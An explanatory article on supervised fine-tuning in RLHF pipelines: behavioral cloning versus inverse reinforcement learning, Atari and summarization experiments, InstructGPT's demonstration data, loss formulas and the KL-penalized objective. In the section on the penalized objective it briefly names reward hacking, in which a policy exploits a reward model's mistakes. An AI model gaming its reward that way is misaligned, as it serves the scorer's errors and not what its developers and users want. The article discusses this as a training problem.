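# Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations inside reinforcement learning from human feedback

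## Demonstrations and comparisons in the early history of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system, today usually a language model, on people's judgments of its output. People pick the best of several outputs. A second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each output, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that score well. Researchers developed the method on video games and simulated robots before applying it to text, and it became widely known through chatbots such as ChatGPT.

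The standard RLHF pipeline starts with learning from examples, although accounts of RLHF often say it replaced this with learning from comparisons. Before collecting comparisons, developers train the model to reproduce sample responses, which people originally wrote by hand. As of late 2026, it is still an open question how much of a finished assistant's behavior comes from this first step and how much from the comparisons.

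### Copying an action, inferring a reward

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to increase it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. In a board game the rules determine the reward, but nobody can write a formula for "a helpful answer", so designers have to get that information from people.

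A demonstration is an example of the wanted behavior, such as a recording of an expert at the controls or, for a language model, a prompt with a response to copy. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's actions without estimating the demonstrator's goal. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a reduction to ordinary supervised learning, with situations as the inputs and actions as the labels. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same for a language model by training a pretrained model further to raise the probability of given responses to given prompts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) classifies SFT as behavioral cloning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the two are closely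 related, since both learn from expert examples without an explicit reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to solve a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Usually the goal is to optimize that reward afterwards. In his lecture slides *Large Language Models and RL from Human Feedback*, the computer scientist Daniel Brown reduces the contrast to the questions of what the human would do and why.

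Suppose a driver on the way to work leaves the highway one exit early, takes a back road, and rejoins the highway past a toll plaza. A policy cloned from a recording of this drive learns to steer right at that exit when in that lane. This works well on the same commute, but another city has no such exit, and the policy has learned nothing else from the recording that it could use there. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm instead searches for a reward under which the detour was the best available choice, such as one that penalizes tolls. With that reward and a map, a planner can route around a toll bridge that the driver has never seen.

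Many other rewards would also explain the turn. The driver may like the view from the back road, hate merging at the plaza, or stop there for coffee, and each of these rewards recommends a different route in the new city. More recordings would help. For example, if the driver took the detour on a morning when the toll was free, that would be evidence against the toll explanation. But the ambiguity is inherent in the problem. Ng and Russell began by characterizing the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and that set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all routes are equally good.

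Abbeel and Ng also used driving as their example of a task whose reward is hard to write down, because a driver trades off so many things at once. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), they proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for some purposes. But the guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations, and much of the appeal of IRL is that a learned reward could be used in other environments. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, describes a four-legged robot for which a learned foot-placement reward carried over to different terrain. The survey recommends learning either the reward or the policy, whichever describes the wanted behavior more compactly.

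### Learning from comparisons alone

Cloning and IRL both need somebody who can do the task. A preference comparison, a judgment that one of two or more outputs is better than another, needs only somebody who can tell good from bad. Few people could steer a one-legged robot through a backflip by setting the forces at its joints, but almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Comparisons could also help a system outperform its demonstrator, since a mediocre player can often recognize better play than their own, while even a perfect copy of that player would be mediocre. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on training language models, still argues that imitation can teach a model whatever people can demonstrate but not what they can only judge.

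In principle, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can outperform the demonstrator, because a system can optimize the inferred reward more effectively than the demonstrator did. But according to Brown, older IRL methods typically could not do much better than the demonstrator and were hard to scale to complex problems. Using ranked examples turns reward learning into a supervised problem, which is a large practical advantage.

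Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that comparisons could train modern neural networks with a practical amount of human effort. They set aside IRL and cloning at the outset because neither applies directly to behavior that people find difficult to demonstrate. Their policy began untrained and acted at random. A person watched pairs of clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. These choices trained a reward model, which gives any piece of behavior a numerical score. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the policy to raise the score, and the cycle repeated with clips from the new policy.

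The step from choices to scores uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model's scores add up to a over one clip and b over the other, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Chess ratings use the same method, with players in place of clips.

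The training used human comparisons and no demonstrations. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons the policy learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time.

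The method depends on the untrained policy producing, by chance, some behavior worth preferring. A robot moving at random will occasionally move in a useful direction. But a labeler would have no basis for choosing between two strings of random tokens, and random play in some Atari games gives labelers almost as little to compare.

### Demonstrations return in Atari

Three of the same researchers helped bring demonstrations back in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which identified two weaknesses of using comparisons alone. A policy that explores at random reaches little of the game, so the clips lack variety and a person can't convey much by choosing between them. Each choice also carries very little information, so an hour of human time yields only a few hundred bits.

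The team's remedy was to clone an expert's play before collecting comparisons. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine games. The team first trained the policy on these recordings, with a loss that pushed the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. The cloned policy then played, an annotator compared clips of its play, and a reward model fitted to the comparisons supplied the reward from then on. The demonstrations stayed permanently in the memory from which the agent drew its training examples, and the margin loss continued to apply to them.

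The main setup used the demonstrations for cloning and trained the reward model only on comparisons between clips of the agent's own play. In a variant called "autolabels", Ibarz and colleagues also used the demonstrations to train the reward model. They paired each of the agent's early clips with a random clip from the expert and automatically labeled the expert's clip as the better one, which added 1,000 labeled pairs to the first 500. They note that this is close to a known form of IRL.

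Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games according to the abstract, and in eight, all but Private Eye, according to the results section. Demonstrations mattered most in games where exploration is hard, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone produced no progress. In Q\*bert, demonstrations with 1,100 comparisons did better than 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Private Eye, the comparisons seriously damaged the cloned policy unless the demonstrations were also used to train the reward model.

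As hoped, the trained agent outscored the demonstrator in two games, Pong and Enduro, but the demonstrator, a game tester, was poor at both. The tester lost at Pong by eight points on average, while the agent won by 19. In Enduro the tester averaged 641 points, and the agent reached about 1,200 with demonstrations and about 1,600 without them, so the demonstrations lowered its score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent started by cloning the tester's play and improved through comparisons, but it reached only about 3,000 points, while the tester averaged over 33,000.

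Most of these numbers come from runs in which the "annotator" was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points in the real game. With human contractors, the results were similar in most games, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the reward model learned to favor hitting the ball too.

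Imitation followed by reinforcement learning was already an old practice by then. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) describes the sequence as common in robotics, with examples from 2009 and 2011, and the first published version of the Go program AlphaGo also began by learning from human games. Ibarz and colleagues contributed a version in which the reward also came from people.

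### From GPT-2 to Reddit summaries

Pretraining on a large body of text makes language models fluent before reinforcement learning begins, so researchers could ask whether they needed demonstrations at all. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and asked labelers to choose the best of four outputs. To keep the policy from producing nonsense that scored well, they added a KL penalty, which grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy's output probabilities and those of a reference model.

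For simple changes of style, people wrote no demonstrations of the target style. The team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books so that it would continue stories, and then used 5,000 comparisons to make the continuations either cheerful or vividly descriptive. Labelers preferred the cheerful continuations to those of the starting model 88% of the time, and the descriptive ones 86% of the time.

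Summarization was the clearest test of demonstrations, because the team trained models with and without them. The models summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summary, marked "TL;DR". The team first trained some models on the human-written summaries and took others straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with 60,000 comparisons. The table combines figures from the paper with those in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which summarizes the same work. ROUGE measures the overlap in wording with a human-written summary.

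| Training after pretraining | Average ROUGE (Reddit / news) | Sentences not copied from the source (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 / 20.6 | 96% / 92% | 6 / 6 |
| Demonstrations only | 11.9 / 31.1 | 97% / 84% | 8 / 19 |
| Comparisons only | 11.2 / 28.7 | 29% / 3% | 26 / 29 |
| Demonstrations, then comparisons | 12.5 / 31.6 | 94% / 70% | 11 / 20 |

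The combined model scores higher on ROUGE, but labelers preferred the model without demonstrations in 80% of Reddit cases and 74% of news cases. Taken at face value, this is evidence that demonstrations made the model worse.

This result is hard to take at face value because the favored model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers also preferred it to the human-written summaries, 96% of the time on Reddit, and they liked a baseline that copies the first three sentences even better. The OpenAI researchers thought the human-written summaries captured the message better, and suspected that labelers were working fast and simply choosing summaries that copied. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the labelers judged summaries than of the value of demonstrations, though it does show that the starting point mattered. A model first trained on human-written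 summaries still wrote mostly its own sentences after the same kind of reinforcement learning, but it was less accurate because it often paraphrased badly.

The follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), made demonstrations the fixed starting point. The team filtered the Reddit data down to 123,169 posts and fine-tuned its models on the summaries that the posters had written. The fine-tuned model wrote the first summaries for labelers to compare, initialized both the policy and the reward model, and served as the reference model in the KL penalty. The team also worked much more closely with its labelers, who now agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

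The human-written summaries were also used to train the reward model, but unlike the expert's clips in the Atari variant, they were not assumed to be better than the alternative. In more than 28,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons, a labeler chose between the poster's own summary and another candidate, and labelers often preferred the other candidate.

Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons over the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%. They explained the gap by noting that training on demonstrations penalizes an invented fact no more than an unusual synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate bad examples along with good ones.

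But the experiment did not test demonstrations and comparisons of equal quality. The demonstrations were summaries written by Reddit users, while the comparisons took trained and supervised labelers thousands of hours. A fair test would have had labelers spend the same amount of time writing excellent summaries. The team acknowledged this but did not run that test because it would have been prohibitively expensive. The models trained with comparisons also wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of their advantage at 6.7 billion parameters. The result shows that careful comparisons improve on a model fine-tuned with existing text, but not how they would fare against equally careful demonstrations.

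OpenAI kept the same order of steps for InstructGPT in 2022 and had its labelers write the demonstrations. Brown lists "supervised finetuning (behavioral cloning) from human demonstrations" as the second step of the likely recipe for ChatGPT, after pretraining. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as widely used as the first stage of alignment pipelines, often before RLHF.

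The claim that comparisons replaced demonstrations thus conflates cloning demonstrations with inferring a reward from them, both of which Christiano and colleagues had set aside in 2017. Cloning returned within a year and a half and has remained in use. Reward inference from demonstrations returned only at the margins, as in the Atari variant, and although researchers now study inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for language models, it is not part of the standard recipe. Loose terminology can obscure this difference, because some papers, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, use "IRL" for any method with a learned reward model, whether the reward comes from demonstrations or from comparisons. In that broader sense, IRL did become standard.

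## How a model is fine-tuned on human-written responses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a pretrained model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller and more selective set of texts, each consisting of a prompt and a human-written response.

### From a prompt to updated weights

Before training, a program joins each prompt to its response, adds markers that show where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins, and splits the result into tokens. Each response token is then an action, and its state is the prompt plus the response tokens before it. Sun (2024) points out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the effect of each action is known exactly, because it adds a token to the end of the text. A demonstration with three response tokens supplies three training examples, each pairing a state with the action the demonstrator took in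 it.

Let x be the prompt, y_1, y_2 and so on the response tokens, and π the probability that the model assigns. The loss on one demonstration is

L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where the sum runs over the response tokens. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of the whole response, so L is minus the logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

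Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a contractor has answered "It's Canberra". For simplicity, each word here counts as one token. The third token marks the end of the response, and the model must learn to produce it too. If the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, it gives the whole response a probability of 0.08, and the loss is about 2.53 nats.

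Training then works out how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter the loss, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The model gives every possible next token a raw score before converting the scores into probabilities. At each position, the loss pushes up the score of the demonstrated token in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes down the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. The table shows one such step, with a step size of 0.5 and, to keep the arithmetic short, only one other token at each position.

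| Demonstrated token | Rival | Probability before | Loss before | Change in score | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's | The | 0.50 | 0.693 | +0.25 | 0.62 | 0.474 |
| Canberra | Sydney | 0.20 | 1.609 | +0.40 | 0.36 | 1.029 |
| End marker | A comma | 0.80 | 0.223 | +0.10 | 0.83 | 0.186 |
| Whole response | | 0.08 | 2.53 | | 0.18 | 1.69 |

The score for "Canberra", the token to which the model gave the lowest probability, increases the most. Real training changes the model's weights rather than changing the scores directly, and the model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update on this example therefore also shifts its answers to other questions, which is how a few thousand demonstrations can change its behavior on prompts that nobody demonstrated.

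At the third position, the model predicts what follows "It's Canberra", even though it would more likely have written "It's Sydney" itself. *How Far Can Camels Go* (2023) uses the standard name for this practice, teacher forcing. The contractor's answer doesn't show what they would have written after "It's Sydney", so there is no correct next token to train on in that case. Teacher forcing is also fast because the whole text exists in advance, so the model can make its predictions for all positions in a single pass. In use, however, the model has to continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes, and errors can build up over a long response.

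### Leaving out the prompt

The model reads the prompt during training, but the program usually sets the loss on prompt tokens to zero because an assistant has to answer questions, not predict which ones people will ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training on prompts wastes learning signal and can cause the model to memorize them. The developers of the Arabic-centered model Jais masked the prompts in this way to avoid penalizing short responses, according to *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023). In the data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the prompts that contractors wrote averaged 437 tokens and the responses 38, so prompts would make up 92% of the total if every token in those examples counted equally.

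There is some evidence against leaving prompt tokens out of the loss. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, included them, leaving out only the template markers. They found that this helped most when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few examples. With one dataset of 13,533 training examples, a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 9.8% of the time, up from 4.4% when the prompt tokens were left out. With the roughly 1,000 carefully chosen examples of *LIMA* (2023), the rate stayed at about 33%. Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced overfitting, since their method produced a higher loss on the training data but a lower one on new data.

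In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) separately varied the weights on prompt and response tokens for five models and three datasets. The conventional setting never had the best average score, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. This probably overstates the benefit, because it compares one fixed setting with the best of 35, chosen on the same benchmarks that measure the gain. The best weight for the prompt was zero in 32 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Masking the prompt looks like a reasonable default that developers could sometimes improve on, particularly with data as lopsided as InstructGPT's.

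### What the loss measures

Averaged over many demonstrations, the loss measures how far the model is from the people who wrote them. Let p(y|x) be the probability that a randomly chosen demonstrator answers prompt x with response y. Then

average of −log π(y|x) = average of −log p(y|x) + average of log [p(y|x) / π(y|x)],

where each average is over responses that demonstrators write. The average of −log p(y|x) is the demonstrators' entropy, which reflects how much their answers vary, and training the model can't change it. The remaining term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrators to the model. Minimizing the loss therefore minimizes this divergence. Sun derives the result both for single tokens and for whole responses.

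In this direction, the divergence is very sensitive to anything that demonstrators do and the model does not. Suppose half of the contractors answer in a short phrase and half in full paragraphs. A model that divides its probability equally between the two styles has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that chooses the phrase 99% of the time has a loss of 2.31, and one that never writes paragraphs has an infinite loss. These losses would be the same even if every reader preferred the short answers. So the model spreads its probability over all the styles in the data, which Sun calls mass-covering behavior. The reverse divergence, which averages over the model's own responses, would be at most 0.69 nats for a model that settled on one of these two styles. Sun concludes that SFT is better suited to closed-ended tasks.

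Developers can also vary the demonstrations deliberately so that the model produces varied responses. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers gave the people writing demonstrations a range of target lengths, roughly 100 to 200 tokens, so that the model would try summaries of different lengths.

No step in this procedure estimates a reward, so every demonstrated token counts equally, whether it is essential or accidental. The Canberra example shows the same problem that Stiennon and colleagues noticed with summaries. The model's loss was 1.61 nats when it favored Sydney over Canberra. If it had favored Canberra but given "It's" a probability of 0.2 because it favored "The" as the opening word, the loss would have been the same, even though no reader cares about that difference. With enough varied examples, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might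 infer a reward that depends on the city but not on the opening word.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* shows that the SFT update equals a reinforcement learning update in which the demonstrated response gets a reward of 1/π(y|x) and every other response gets zero. By this formula, the demonstrated response "It's Canberra" would get 12.5, and "The capital is Canberra" would get zero. But this reward comes from rearranging the equation, not from inferring what the contractor wanted, and it would have the same form if the contractor had answered "Sydney". The title of Sun's paper describes SFT as inverse reinforcement learning, but the paper classifies ordinary SFT as behavioral cloning.

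Some newer methods weight tokens unequally. The same survey describes Token Cleaning, which drops tokens that contribute little to the model's learning, and DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gave it. DFT would reduce the weight of "Canberra" to a fifth, so its weights don't reflect how much a token matters to the reader.

### InstructGPT's demonstrations

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI carried out this step for InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them partly by a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, and wrote responses to delicate prompts. Researchers graded the written responses from 1 to 7. They looked for an average grade of 6 and about 75% agreement with their own judgments.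 When writing demonstrations, contractors tried to infer what the author of the prompt wanted and skipped prompts that were too unclear. For the training data, they put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness.

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so its customers seldom sent it plain instructions. Contractors therefore wrote both the prompts and the responses used to train the first InstructGPT model. Once that model was available to customers, in early 2021, OpenAI could collect prompts from them too. Customers supplied 1,430 of the 12,725 prompts in the supervised training set, and contractors wrote the other 11,295, although OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the demonstrations as responses to prompts that customers had submitted.

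The usual figure of about 13,000 prompts overstates the variety of InstructGPT's demonstration data. Contractors wrote some instructions, such as one to label the sentiment of a tweet, along with several queries and answers for each. The team turned each set into several training examples by using one answer as the response and placing other query-answer pairs in the prompt as examples. This probably explains much of the difference in length between responses to contractors' prompts, which had a median of 18 tokens, and responses to customers' prompts, which had a median of 39. Many of the demonstrations were thus closer to a label or a sentence than to the long answers that people now associate with chatbots. All the demonstrations, including those set aside for validation, totaled only about 620,000 tokens.

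The team fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The largest model processed eight examples per update, for a total of about 25,000 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its starting value. It fell slowly at first and leveled off near the end, so the model made large changes early and small adjustments late. The team tried five starting rates for the largest model and seven for each of the smaller ones.

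To discourage memorization, the team used a residual dropout of 0.2, which randomly zeroes a fifth of the values that each layer passes on during training. According to Ouyang and colleagues, supervised training of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Training past the lowest validation loss

Developers normally check for overfitting by computing the loss on demonstrations kept out of training. This validation loss falls while the model is learning things that carry over to new prompts, and tends to rise once it is mostly memorizing. InstructGPT's validation loss worsened after a single epoch, which would usually be a reason to stop, but further epochs raised both reward-model scores and human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose among checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training)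 by reward-model score, which they had found predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

Validation loss and raters' judgments can disagree because validation loss depends on the probability the model assigns to one person's wording, while raters see only what the model writes. Suppose demonstrators use two equally good openings equally often. Early in training, the model gives each of them a probability of 45% and gives a bad opening 10%. Later it gives the good openings 94% and 5%, and the bad one 1%. The model now begins badly only a tenth as often, but its average loss on the demonstrators' openings has almost doubled, from 0.80 to 1.53 nats, because it has become overconfident about which good opening a person would choose.

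Some evidence from pretraining supports this kind of explanation. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes models whose scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving while their validation loss rose. A multiple-choice score depends on the gap between the loss on the correct option and the loss on the wrong ones, rather than on the loss itself, and that gap was still widening.

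Later work found results similar to InstructGPT's. In the experiments for *LIMA*, perplexity on held-out text, which increases with the average loss per token, rose as the quality of responses graded by ChatGPT improved, so the researchers chose checkpoints by hand using 50 validation examples. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that using validation loss to decide when to stop would have ended training after about two epochs, though its judge rated responses after eight epochs as good or better. It also warns that more epochs eventually erode a model's general ability to follow instructions.

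*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same divergence when training on long chains of reasoning. Accuracy on reasoning tests improved with every increase in the number of epochs, even as validation loss rose and the models memorized their training examples almost perfectly. Models trained only once on each of 51,200 different examples did not reliably end their answers, so repetition may help partly by teaching simple behaviors such as ending an answer. The paper also suggests that repetition brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining.

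Validation loss is a better guide to model quality when variety matters. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of programming tasks, the loss on one benchmark was lowest after the second epoch, at 0.389, and had risen to 0.501 by the fifth. The epoch with the lowest loss was also among the best by pass@100, which counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds. This is roughly what we would expect from the KL interpretation. Covering many approaches helps a model when it has a hundred attempts, but the variety doesn't help someone who reads only one answer.

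The reward model used to choose checkpoints had learned from human comparisons, so even InstructGPT's supervised baseline did not depend on demonstrations alone. This matters when comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, although the human comparisons affected only the choice of checkpoint, not the training updates. OpenAI started reinforcement learning from models trained in separate, much shorter supervised runs. These runs lasted two epochs and mixed in 10% pretraining data, and the team chose their learning rates for low validation loss on both the demonstrations and the pretraining text.

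## How the fine-tuned model shapes the reward model and the reinforcement learning

Developers use the model trained on demonstrations throughout the rest of the RLHF pipeline, as OpenAI did for Reddit summaries. The model generates most of the responses that people compare, and its weights can initialize the reward model. It is also the starting point and the reference model for reinforcement learning.

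### From rankings to a reward model

For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs to compare. According to Ouyang and colleagues, most of these responses came from supervised models and some from models trained with reinforcement learning. The comparisons therefore mostly cover the kinds of answers that a demonstration-trained model gives. If that model never answers in verse, for example, labelers cannot show whether they like verse, and the reward model can only extrapolate.

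For a pair in which labelers preferred response y_w to response y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with whole responses in place of video clips. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher, 0.69 if the two tie, and 1.31 if the preferred response scores one point lower. The team averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt and processed those pairs together. Shuffling the pairs into one large dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, since each response appeared in several pairs.

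The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. OpenAI chose a constant that made the average score of the human-written demonstrations zero.

A reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Accounts conflict on where InstructGPT's reward model got its initial weights. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as starting from the SFT model in the main text of the original paper, but from GPT-3 in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. According to the original appendix, the final reward model began as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on public language benchmarks, mostly "for historical reasons". Starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results, so InstructGPT's reward model did not need to start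 from the SFT model.

The same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored policies of all three sizes, including the one with 175 billion parameters. It also supplied the starting weights for the value function, which estimates how much reward a partly written response will receive during reinforcement learning.

### The penalized objective

Reinforcement learning starts with a copy of the SFT model. The copy receives a customer's prompt and writes a response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes responses that scored better than expected more likely. Including the penalty, training tries to maximize

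average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))],

where π is the policy, π_SFT is the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI used a β of 0.02.

The penalty is the reverse of the divergence that supervised fine-tuning minimizes, so it discourages the policy much less from narrowing what it learned from the demonstrations than from going beyond them. At OpenAI's setting, dropping a style that the SFT model used half the time incurs a penalty of at most about 0.014 reward points. Adopting a style that the SFT model almost never used incurs a much larger one.

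*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives two purposes for the penalty: preserving the reference model's knowledge and limiting reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, add a third that would apply even with a perfect reward model. Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response. That might be acceptable for a summary, but it is a loss when the model is asked for a story, because it would tell the same one every time.

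### Demonstrations as a prior

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, let

π\*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) + β log Z(x). When we substitute this into the objective, π_SFT cancels and leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof, and Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, where the SFT model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Demonstrations influence the finished model by shaping this prior, which also contains everything the model kept from pretraining.

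Suppose the SFT model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(1/β).

| β | Factor by which B's odds rise | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

With a strong penalty, the model still usually gives the answer the demonstrations favored, even though the other answer scores higher. The last row uses InstructGPT's setting. A one-point lead means labelers would choose B about 73% of the time. If InstructGPT's training had reached its optimum, this modest preference would have outweighed almost any difference in the SFT model's probabilities.

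An answer with an SFT probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the factor multiplies zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this in terms of the objective, where the penalty makes it impossible to give that answer any probability. Language models don't assign exact zeros to text, but very small probabilities have a similar effect in practice. If the example also included an answer C with an SFT probability of one in a billion and a reward of 5, the optimal policy at a β of 0.2 would give C about 82% of the time. But training can't raise C's score until the policy happens to write C. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 256,000 responses in total. Even if all of them had answered this prompt, the chance of C appearing at the SFT model's rate would have been about 1 in 4,000.

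### Where real training ends up

The formula describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited sampling and a model that could represent any distribution. Developers stop long before that, and stopping early may restrain the policy as much as the penalty does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence from the reference. The penalties raise the policy's score from the reward model at the same divergence, but they don't increase the reward that the developers actually want.

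InstructGPT's final objective also included a term that rewarded the policy for predicting pretraining text. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with pretrained GPT-3 as the reference, the pretraining term largely reversed this decline. Raising β to 100 times its usual value, which held the policy closer to the reference, did not reverse it.

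How the policy changes during training also affects the result. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, can lose the advantage of a good starting model. The policy's probability of producing the best responses can shrink until its coverage of them is exponentially worse than the starting model's, and training then becomes exponentially slow.

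Some developers try to avoid stalls by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so in theory several rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by the number of rounds. Yet *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering β did not match the results of resetting the reference. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their Bayesian account doesn't explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence in earlier RLHF experiments.

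### Reinforcement needs something to reinforce

Answer C illustrates the exploration problem that also held back untrained Atari players: reinforcement learning can reward only what the model sometimes produces.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by changing how often a model produced a 14-word film quotation about a box of chocolates. They fine-tuned one version of each model on a mixture of 20% this quotation and 80% other film lines, which made it more likely to produce the quotation. They trained a second version to avoid it and left a third unchanged. They then used reinforcement learning to reward only outputs that contained the exact quotation. The table shows how often two of the versions produced it in 10,000 samples, before and after reinforcement learning.

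| Model | Fine-tuned on the quotation | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% |

The versions trained to avoid the quotation started at 0% and stayed there. The rows differ in model size as well as starting probability, so the fairest comparisons are within a row. For the smallest model, fine-tuning raised the starting rate by less than eight percentage points but the final rate by more than 90 points. The largest model's results show that size alone doesn't help if the behavior never appears.

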